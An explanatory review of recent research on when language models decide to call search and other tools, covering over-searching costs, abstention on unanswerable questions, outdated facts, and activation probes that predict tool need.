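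Forced search still lowered GPT-5.5's average score by 8 points on the short factual questions and GPT-OSS's by 8 points on the users' questions. An average over a whole task doesn't depend on which answers turned out well the first time, so the harm is not just an artefact. Some of it may come from the setup, because the models saw snippets instead of whole pages and could write at most 512 tokens. A better search tool might do less harm.

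### Stated need and actual searches

To measure perceived need, the researchers asked each model about each question without describing the search tool. They used three wordings: a true-or-false field for whether it needed a tool, "Do you need help to answer the question?" and "Do you know the answer to the question?" The replies varied noticeably with the wording, which alone makes them unreliable.

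The models' reports of whether they needed help also matched their behaviour to different degrees. GPT-OSS mostly searched when it had reported needing help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed none, and Llama searched regardless of what it had reported.

The models' searches were only loosely related to whether searching helped. In a repeat of the task with Perplexity's search engine, searching improved GPT-OSS's answers on 173 of 500 names. When it could choose whether to search, GPT-OSS searched for 79 of those 173 (46%) and for 65 of the other 327 (20%). Classifiers trained on the models' activations estimated the need for a search better than the models' own reports did, but they were much less successful at estimating its utility.

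### The cost of a correct answer

A model that searches can also fail to stop. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured this with a score called Tokens Per Correctness:

(tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches) ÷ number of correct responses,

where each quantity is a total over all the questions. The weights reflect typical prices. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once, the question costs 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000. If it handles two such questions and gets one right, its cost per correct response is 2,000.

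The researchers tested models on nearly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). A correct response to unanswerable questions is to abstain or point out the problem. The models could search up to ten times, normally in a copy of Wikipedia.

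This table gives results for two pairs of models. In each pair, one model reasons at length before answering (o4-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking) and the other does not. The first figure in each cell is the result without search, and the second is with search.

| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% → 71.7% | 53.5% → 47.6% | 176 → 828 |
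| o4-mini | 62.5% → 73.2% | 52.3% → 49.2% | 722 → 1,020 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7% → 72.1% | 52.8% → 52.5% | 281 → 812 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2% → 72.8% | 53.3% → 51.2% | 1,118 → 1,292 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that over-searching is worse in reasoning models, but their figures only partly support this. Their measure of resource use counts the tokens a model writes while thinking, so reasoning models score high before they run any searches, and adding search increased their scores by less. On questions that each model got right, the reasoning model o4-mini averaged 0.41 searches and GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.83. Making o4-mini reason harder tripled its resource use but changed its accuracy on either kind of question by about a point at most. The clearest case of excess is OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, a system built to run long series of searches, which scored about 38,900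 per correct response, 221 times the figure for GPT-4o-mini without search.

To count unnecessary searches directly, the researchers took the correct responses, cut each series of searches short and had the model answer with what it had found so far. On average, models ran 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. This is another hindsight measure, since there may be good reason to check a second source even when the first search gives the right answer. Even so, very long searches are hard to justify on these questions. Allowing o4-mini one search raised its overall accuracy from 57.4% to 59.9%, and allowing three raised it to 60.9%. With up to nineteen, accuracy was 60.1%, at about twice the cost of three.

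Poor search results also make models search more. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages multiplied the average cost by 3.6, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%.

#### Unanswerable questions

Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from about 61% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly. Search therefore seems to make models worse at abstaining, but the effect is small for most of them.

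Search results make a much larger difference. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 16 to 20% of the time when all the relevant text appeared to support an answer, and 89 to 99% of the time when all of it suggested there was no answer. Text suggesting that a question has no answer is rare, because people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. GPT-4o-mini also abstained less often after a run of answerable questions earlier in the conversation.

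Telling the six models that they could abstain raised their average rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and reduced their costs by about a quarter, though accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Some over-searching may therefore occur because models treat every question as answerable.

### Facts that have changed since training

The question "Who won the 2030 World Cup?" can't be answered until 2030, so a model needs to know today's date to decide whether to search for the winner. That date isn't in its weights. The model also needs some idea of when its own knowledge ends, which models are poor at judging. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models about 18 facts that change over time, such as who holds a title, and worked out which year each answer implied. No model's answers pointed consistently to one year. The versions trained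 to follow instructions declined more than half the questions and gave an answer that was current at the end of their training data only 25% of the time.

Many questions depend on the date without mentioning it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes asking Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model cited outdated US standards and did not mention that the level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. A model with a search tool may fail in the same way, because the question contains no sign that the answer may have changed recently.

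Elbadry and colleagues found that existing measures of a model's uncertainty were close to useless for spotting changed facts, so they trained a probe to do it. The probe uses the activations at the start of an answer to predict whether a post or a company has changed hands since the model's training data ended. On facts the probe had not seen, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93 across six models with up to 9 billion parameters.

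It is surprising that this works, because a model can't have read about events that happened after its training data ended. Part of the explanation may be that some posts change hands more often than others. If a post changes hands ρ times a year on average, the chance of at least one change in t years is

1 − e^(−ρt).

A football club that replaces its coach every two years has a ρ of 0.5 per year, so three years after the cutoff the chance that the coach has changed is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. Elbadry and colleagues tested this formula as an alternative to the probe. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe had an AUROC of 0.91.

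The probe must therefore also be using something else. The activations might reflect how long the current coach has been in the job, or reports that the coach was about to leave. The cutoff dates may also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, so some models may have seen a few of the changes that supposedly came after their cutoffs.

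The researchers then simulated an agent that could check only 20% of its answers. Checking at random would find about 20% of the outdated ones. The formula found 49% without any access to the model, and the probe found 63%. A similar probe trained to detect wrong answers found only 29%, so an agent that looks up the answers it is most likely to have got wrong would miss most of the outdated ones, at least with models of this size.

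#### Search results go out of date too

Text that a model has already retrieved can also become outdated. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user returns to the subject later. An hour-old share price needs to be looked up again, while a published specification probably doesn't. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed.

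They scored 18 models by averaging how often each called the tool when people wanted it to and how often each refrained when people didn't. Random guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps on the messages, the models couldn't tell how much time had passed, and the best scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Timestamps led most models to call the tool more often in both kinds of case, so they didn't get much better at choosing when to search.

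The Qwen models' reasoning suggests why, since it mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to consider the time had little effect. But detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, and further training on such cases greatly improved small open models. The models in this test are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Should a model search only when it has to?

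Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an agent should call a tool only when it can't complete a task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. In their summary of the revised paper, *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026), they go further and argue that an agent should call a tool if and only if reasoning alone can't resolve its remaining uncertainty. An agent can break this rule in two ways, which *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) calls "tool bypass" (answering directly without the necessary evidence) and "over-delegation" (querying a tool when internal knowledge is enough).

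The argument for searching less is that searches cost money and can make answers worse. GPT-5.5, for example, scored lower on short factual questions when it was forced to search. As models improve, a search is less likely to help but can mislead just as easily, so always searching should become a worse policy for questions whose answers don't change. It was a good policy for most of the open models on the 500 names because they knew much less.

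As a rule for when to search, though, "if and only if" is too strong in one direction. Neither reasoning nor searching can resolve a model's uncertainty about who will win a future World Cup, but an agent that followed the rule literally would search anyway, which is the behaviour Xie and colleagues criticise. The 2025 wording avoids this by making need a necessary but not sufficient condition for searching.

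The rule also depends on what "reliably" means. A model that is right 90% of the time may be reliable enough for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose. Xie and colleagues accept that long searches can be justified in medicine, and that legal research needs such thorough coverage that the idea of over-searching hardly applies. If the standard of reliability rises with the stakes, the rule comes close to weighing a search's expected benefit against its drawbacks. If the standard is fixed, the rule will sometimes forbid a quick search that would prevent a serious mistake.

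Models may also have reasons to search that have little to do with whether they know the answer. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) compares an agent to someone solving a Rubik's Cube who turns the whole cube to see the hidden faces. This makes the next move easier to judge, even though it doesn't solve any of the cube. The paper recommends that an agent check whether its evidence is ready before it answers or acts. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent refunding a customer's charge. If the agent looked up a different charge for the same amount, it had no evidence for refunding this one, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

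Something similar applies to ordinary questions. A user can't inspect a model's weights, but can open a page the model cites. If a search confirms a correct answer, the score doesn't change, so the search has zero utility by Wu and colleagues' measure. Yet the user now has a source and better grounds for relying on the answer. That could easily justify the search for someone who has to act on the answer or defend it to others. The source is much less useful to someone settling a bet, and has no value if the page is wrong.

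Outdated facts are the hardest case for a rule based on the model's own uncertainty. A model that confidently names a former governor has no uncertainty to resolve, so it would skip the search and give the wrong name, having followed the rule as far as it could tell. Wang and colleagues could rightly reply that the search was necessary and the model misjudged its own reliability, but that doesn't help the model decide whether to search. For questions about who holds a post, what something costs or what a regulation currently requires, it would be safer to base that decision on how often such facts change, however sure the model is of its answer.

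## Do models hold a signal that they need a search and fail to act on it?

A model that searches at the wrong times may have a poor estimate of what it knows, or it may have a good estimate that barely affects what it does. If the estimate is good, developers could read it from the model's activations and act on it themselves. Wu and colleagues' classifiers, which used activations, predicted when a search was needed better than the models' own reports did, which suggests the second explanation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for that explanation explicitly in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*.

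### When2Tool

The When2Tool benchmark has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools. They cover three kinds of problem for which a model might need a tool: calculations that may be too large, facts it may not know, and procedures it may not be able to follow without mistakes. Each kind has five environments with separate tasks and one that chains three steps together. Every environment has three levels of difficulty.

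| Kind of need | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | (39006255142 × 342002902703) − 702386298 |
| Knowledge | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | The year of the Accord of Velmorath, an invented treaty |
| Procedure | The output of a one-line program | The output of a short loop | The output of a loop that runs for 111 steps |

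The researchers tested four Qwen3 models and two Llama models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion weights. Without tools, the models solved 69% of the easy tasks on average, 54% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. With tools and no instructions about when to use them, they called tools freely. The largest Llama model made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut an average of 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, and accuracy fell by 6.3 and 11.1 points respectively. Skipping a call is bound to lower accuracy more on hard tasks, where tools matter more. The number of calls the models skipped on hard tasks, which they can rarely solve alone, is better evidence that they chose poorly which calls to skip.

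Discouraging tool use had very different effects on the individual models in these averages. The three smaller Qwen models lost 16 to 19 points, but the largest Qwen model lost less than one. Both Llama models became slightly more accurate with about a fifth fewer calls.

Having the models reason about whether they needed a tool helped some of the Qwen models decide whether to call one. It hurt the Llama models, whose accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% and from 83.1% to 47.9%. They wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

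### Reading need from the activations

To train a probe, the researchers had each model answer 900 tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and joined the values from all layers into one list. They fitted a logistic regression to these lists, which gives each value a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the task needs a tool. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. The probes did worst on the medium tasks, at 0.83 to 0.91.

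Probe&Prefill, the researchers' method for using this signal, compares the probe's probability that the model needs a tool with a threshold. If the probability is below the threshold, software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool," and if it is above, with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite of what the opening says. Raising the threshold cuts more tool calls. At 0.5, the method cut calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points.

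| Model | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy change, "use sparingly" prompt | Accuracy change, Probe&Prefill | Change in calls, Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | −18.0 | +0.1 | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | −18.5 | −0.7 | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | −16.3 | −1.3 | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | +1.1 | +5.2 | −34% |

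The method works well on the Qwen models, but the Llama results fit the argument poorly. For the 8B model, the "use sparingly" prompt gave 81.4% accuracy with 2,868 calls, while Probe&Prefill gave 68.9% with 2,770. For the 70B model, accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 89.2%, and the number of calls hardly changed, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. The threshold determines which sentence each reply starts with. Since changing it made so little difference, the probe's judgements can explain little of the 5-point gain. Sun, Liu and colleagues note that the sentence has little effect on this model.

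Replacing the probe with simpler signals lowered accuracy on Qwen3-4B. When each method made about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy, asking the model whether it could solve the task without tools gave 87.1%, and using the model's probability of starting a tool call gave 85.6%. The activations therefore held some information about whether the model needed a tool that was less visible in its outputs.

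When2Tool's simulated tools always hold the answer, so a call nearly always helps with a task the model can't do alone. Real search doesn't always return the answer. On six sets of ordinary questions, Qwen3-4B's probe had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.84. Probe&Prefill cut searches most on two-step questions drawn from Wikipedia, by 56%, and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. Oddly, a prompt saying that tool use was mandatory cut searches on the same questions by 53% without a probe, with accuracy of 36.0%. On Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, the probe cut searches by 6% and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%. With 250 questions, a difference of 3 points could easily be chance.

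### A gap between knowing and acting

Cheng and colleagues looked for where models' decisions about using a tool go wrong. They counted a tool as needed if a model failed any of ten attempts without it. They tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search tool. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how often each model's behaviour would not have matched its need if it had never called the tool.

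| Task and model | Needed, not called | Called, not needed | Total mismatch | If it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 14.4% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
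| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In seven of the eight cases, the model would have matched its needs better by never using the tool, which shows how little its calls had to do with need. This doesn't make never searching a good policy, because the count treats a wasted search and a missed one as equally bad. The models also didn't share one bias. Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often and searched too little.

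The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The need probe did well on arithmetic and worse on facts. In a larger Llama model with 70 billion weights, it scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the layers and token positions tested for arithmetic, compared with 40% for TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a long expression looks hard, while the difficulty of a factual question is hard to tell from its wording. If so, part of the arithmetic signal describes the problem and would be much the same for any model.

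The call probe did well on both tasks. Pushing the activations along the direction it had learned corrected 66% of Qwen3-8B's missed searches on TruthfulQA and at least 94% of the wrong decisions in every other test.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In some middle layers, the need and call directions partly agreed. At the last token and last layer, which determine the model's next token, they were nearly at right angles, with cosines in the 70B model of −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA. For each question, the researchers then compared the actual need, the need probe's prediction, and whether the model made a call. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the model's choice was wrong, even where the probe's prediction had very high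 confidence. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap".

The right angle between the two directions is weak evidence that a model holds a signal it fails to act on. If a model's search calls have little to do with its needs, directions fitted to each have little reason to line up, so the angle largely reflects that mismatch. Directions that have the same effect can also be far apart. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B at angles of 50 to 81 degrees to one another. Pushing the model along any of them turned most of its made-up answers into the opening words of a refusal.

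The tracing depends on treating the probe's output as the model's belief. The researchers fitted the probe to the need labels but did not fit the model's calls to anything. If the activations contain usable information, the probe will therefore tend to be right more often than the calls, and most mismatches will appear to come from a failure to act.

To reduce the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues used the probe to control tool calls. When the probe predicted need, software forced the token that starts a tool call, and otherwise it blocked that token. On new questions, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 37.8% to 14.8% on arithmetic and from 28.7% to 15.9% on TruthfulQA. Because the probe determines every call, the lower figures are its error rates. On TruthfulQA they are about 6 and 12 points lower than the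 mismatch from never searching, so the probe does pick up something useful about facts. The experiment measured whether calls matched need but not whether the answers improved.

Asking the models whether they needed a tool gave much worse estimates. Their yes-or-no answers correlated with actual need at between −0.04 and 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question. For 18 to 49% of the questions, asking also changed whether the model called a tool.

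### Missing knowledge or strange questions?

When2Tool's hard factual tasks all concern invented things, such as the "coolant class for Taskforce Nimbus-73" or the number of cards in a Zephyr deck. This guarantees that no model knows the answer, but it also lets a probe separate these tasks from "the capital of France" just by how strange the names are. A probe could do this using only the unfamiliar-name components that Ferrando and colleagues found. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) has the same limitation because it measures the boundary of a model's knowledge with probes that distinguish real entities from synthetic ones.

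The probes may also have learned which kinds of task a model usually fails. The training and test tasks came from the same 15 environments, each with its own tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations at the last prompt token change with the list of tools even when the request stays the same, so a probe could recognise the environment from its tools. Sun, Liu and colleagues got similar results when they trained probes on three of the five environments in each category, but they tested on all five, including those three.

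They also trained a probe on Qwen3-4B only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, it gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on the model's own failures. The small difference may reflect self-knowledge, but the difficulty probe was also trained on a third less data, with no medium tasks. The researchers acknowledge they have not ruled out surface cues to difficulty.

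A more informative test uses errors about familiar subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two small models incomplete factual sentences and sorted the wrong completions by cause. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is probably drawing on a real link between Obama and Chicago. If it names a city for someone it knows nothing about, it has no such link. To tell these errors apart, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. If this changed the predicted answer more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association.

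On Llama 3 8B, existing detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors driven by one. The activations behind the association-driven errors looked much like those behind correct answers. After training to refuse, the model refused 82% of the time for errors without an association and 33% for errors driven by one.

Associated errors made up only 16% of errors, so a detector could miss most of them and still get a good overall score. They accounted for 14% of completions about well-known subjects, compared with 1% for the least-known. These detectors are therefore poor at catching errors about famous subjects, as the familiar-name signal is. The sorting method may exaggerate the contrast, because it classes errors as associated when they depend on the subject's name, as correct answers do. But associated errors also resembled correct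 answers when the researchers disturbed other parts of the computation.

Probes can detect more than odd or difficult wording, at least in some models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports probes that separated known from unknown questions with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 in three models. Question length alone reached at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. However, the "unknown" questions were ones the model got wrong in all eight attempts, so the test left out the borderline cases, where deciding whether to search is hardest.

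Kazei compared probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and domain. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would be right, the activations added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy on a new set of 784 questions. For Llama 3.2 3B on two standard trivia sets, they added 21 to 25 points, which was 2.2 to 5.7 times what they added for Qwen on the same sets. Much of Llama's signal also carried over between question sets. One possible reason is that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong. A usable signal may therefore depend on how a developer trained the model.

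Even a strong probe can add little to the evidence already available without it. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), one task depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, and adding activations to the other available evidence improved the score by at most 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, where the other evidence was weaker, activations added 0.03 to 0.06.

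### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's decision. Cheng and colleagues showed that pushing along the call direction changes calls, but they did not test the need direction in the same way. They argue that such a test would be meaningless because no output faithfully shows what a model believes, and they accept that their evidence about need is only correlational. But researchers could still observe whether pushing towards "need" leads to more searches. If it did, the signal would probably have some influence on the decision. No increase would support the idea that models hold the signal but fail to act on it.

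Steering a model with words also doesn't show whether it holds a signal that it fails to act on. When Kazei forced the opening words of a refusal on Qwen3-1.7B, about a third of the replies became full refusals, the same share as when Kazei pushed the model's activations. Probe&Prefill could likewise work because models tend to continue from whatever opening they get, whether or not it agrees with any estimate they have of their need to search.

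A signal can also reach a model's output scores without changing its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered "YES" every time, though half the conclusions did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the gap between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. The model answered "YES" even to invalid conclusions because its scores had a constant bias towards "YES". Correcting for that bias raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations.

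Much apparent hidden knowledge may be of this kind. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on three knowledge benchmarks. In all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, a direction in the activations was worse than the model's own output at identifying the right answer. For tool calls, a constant bias is unlikely to be the full explanation. When Sun, Liu and colleagues moved the threshold on Qwen3-4B's own probability of calling a tool, they recovered less than the probe did.

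A bias towards calling could come from the prompt. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks that differed only in one verb. The model called a tool with a probability of 0.85 when the request was worded neutrally, but only 0.004 when it was asked to "discuss" or "explore" the same code. The instructions for formatting tool calls were enough to create the tendency to call, and words asking for discussion suppressed it. A direction the researchers derived from these tasks also controlled calls to a web search tool.

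This could explain much over-calling even if the model makes no mistake about what it knows. A model can respond to wording that suggests the user wants an action without estimating whether it could answer without a tool. The prompts came from pairs chosen because changing the verb changed the decision, so they don't show how much wording matters in ordinary questions. Still, the direction also suppressed calls in requests that contained none of these verbs.

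### Poor self-knowledge or free tool calls?

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, attribute unnecessary tool use to models misjudging what they know and to rewards that don't penalise tool calls. They tested models on mathematics with a Python interpreter. On school maths problems that models usually solved unaided, the models still averaged 0.93 calls per problem, barely fewer than on harder ones. Access to the tool lowered accuracy on the easy problems in 14 of 16 models. Gemini 3's accuracy, for instance, fell from 98% to 86%. Selecting problems that models had usually solved without the tool probably inflates the drop slightly.

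To measure what a model could do alone, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each problem without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls even on problems that it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, yet it often made no call on those it got right less than 20% of the time. They conclude that models misperceive their own abilities. The behaviour also fits a gap between knowing and acting, because a model that knew it could solve a problem but called the tool anyway would produce the same counts.

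Their first remedy was preference training, which adjusts a model to favour one response from each pair it is shown. Both responses in a pair addressed the same problem, but the favoured one used few calls and the other used many. Average calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for a 32B model already trained to use tools, with small gains in accuracy. The researchers describe this as aligning the models' perceived knowledge with their actual knowledge. But the pairs directly teach a preference for fewer calls, so the result could occur without any change in self-knowledge.

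The evidence about reward is stronger because the researchers changed the reward. When reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, a 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. They then continued training, with each call reducing the reward for a correct answer by 0.05. Across three maths tests, the 7B model averaged 1.7 calls, compared with 5.1 under the original reward, and its accuracy was 1.1 points lower. A 32B model averaged 1.1 calls instead of 2.8, and its accuracy was 0.9 points higher.

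Zeng and colleagues' theory uses the same rule as before, that a model should call the tool when p1 − p0 exceeds the penalty for calling it. If the reward doesn't penalize calls, any gain in accuracy justifies one, however small, and a model that calls constantly may be doing what training rewarded. But calls that lower accuracy aren't justified even without a penalty. To explain those, they propose that models underestimate their memory and trust tools too much, though they did not measure either estimate directly.

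Reward can't be the only cause, since general open models without this kind of tool training still averaged 0.86 calls on the easy problems, compared with 1.42 for models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. But a reward that doesn't penalize tool calls could help explain why a model might have a signal of whether it needs a tool and not act on it. When tools usually help and calls aren't penalized, a model gains little by learning to skip a call when it already knows the answer.

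## Can a model predict whether a search will succeed?

An accurate sense of what it knows gives a model p0, its chance of being right without a search. To decide whether to search, it also needs p1, its chance of being right with one, and that depends on things outside the model. The earlier examples assumed that a model always reads a found answer correctly. Without that assumption,

p1 = f × u + (1 − f) × m,

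where f is the chance that the search finds the answer, u is the chance that the model then uses it correctly, and m is the chance that the model is right anyway when the search fails.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that is handling an order and needs a specification that may be in the company's records. It calculates f, the chance that a search finds the specification, by multiplying the chance that the records contain it by the chance that one pass through them finds it if they do. The paper assumes that the agent knows or has estimated both probabilities, and leaves other cases to future research.

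Small errors in these numbers can add up. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time from memory. The index has a 90% chance of containing the answer, a search has a 90% chance of finding it if it's there, and the model has a 90% chance of using it correctly. When the search fails, the model is right half the time. Then f is 0.81 and p1 is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.82, so searching adds 12 points. If the model estimated its accuracy from memory correctly but put the other four probabilities 10 points too low, it would calculate p1 as 0.66 and wrongly decide not to search.

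### Wording, ranking and reading

The wording of a query can matter as much as what the index contains. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) tested eight models on finding the same 70 papers, with three queries per paper. The models succeeded 6.2% of the time with basic queries, 27.5% with intermediate ones and 48.2% with expert ones, which contained distinctive technical clues. An agent that predicts whether a search will succeed before writing the query therefore has to anticipate how specific the query will be.

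The effect of wording also depends on the retriever, the program that ranks the documents. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 retrievers on 12 sets of questions that are hard to match to the right documents, and scored each retriever from 0 to 100 on how high it placed relevant documents in its top ten. BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, scored 14.5 with the original queries and 27.0 when GPT-4 expanded them with its own reasoning. But expanded queries made results slightly worse for programming puzzles and competition mathematics, where the original questions were already precise. Replacing words with synonyms lowered one retriever's score from 24.1 to 18.7 and raised another's from 23.3 to 24.5. An agent usually can't see which retriever its search tool uses, so it has little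 basis for predicting these effects.

Even a relevant page can make a model's answer worse. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the winner of the most NBA MVP awards. When given a passage about him that mentioned winning "the award a record six times" but left out his name, the model got the answer wrong.

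### Estimators of need and utility

Wu and colleagues tried to estimate both need and utility before a search. For each of six open models, they trained small neural networks on the activations at the last token of the prompt. One network predicted need, another predicted whether a search would improve the answer, and a third did the same with a description of the search tool added to the prompt. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

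| Task | Need | Utility | Utility, with tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs about 500 names | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Questions from real users | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The need estimators' advantage over the models' own reports was largest for the smaller models. The utility estimators were sometimes better than chance, but they couldn't reliably rank questions by how much a search would help. Describing the tool made little difference, probably because the description mentions web search but doesn't include what the web has on "Sky Blue".

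Wu and colleagues conclude that utility is substantially harder to estimate than need. That is clearly true for the names but much less so for the other two tasks. On the short factual questions, the models were right 17 to 44% of the time without a search and 62 to 76% with one. When a search helps with most of the questions a model can't answer, an estimate of need is also a fair estimate of utility. On the users' questions, neither estimate was much better than guessing.

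Ranking questions by need can still improve scores when searches are limited. When the researchers allowed searches for only 40% of the names, one Qwen model scored 0.78 if the need estimator chose which names to search. It scored 0.74 with its own choices, about what random selection would have given. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 with either method but used fewer searches when it made its own choices. The comparison favours the estimator because it could rank all 500 names before any searching began, whereas the researchers kept each model's earliest searches until they reached the limit.

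### Query performance prediction

Search engine specialists have worked on a related problem, query performance prediction, since at least 2002. The aim is to estimate how good a set of search results is without anyone checking whether the documents are relevant. It was meant for searches by people, but several groups have adapted it to language models.

Some methods for predicting whether a search will succeed need only the query and statistics about the collection. A common one measures how rare the query's words are, since rare words should make it easier to pick out the right documents. It takes the natural logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of 21 million passages, a word found in 210 of them scores 11.5, and one found in 2.1 million scores 2.3. Other methods run the search and examine the results, for example by checking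 whether the top few documents score well above the rest, or whether a stronger ranking program would have chosen the same ones.

The simplest signal of this type is the score of the top result, but it is a poor predictor. Abdallah and colleagues tested how well it separated queries that had a relevant document in the top ten from those that didn't. BM25 had the highest AUROC of the 14 retrievers, at 0.60, and the retriever that ranked documents best had 0.58. BM25's score is probably unreliable in part because it adds up a score for each word in the query, so a document can get a high total on a long query without being a good match. Queries averaged about 90 tokens in some of the tasks and over 800 in another.

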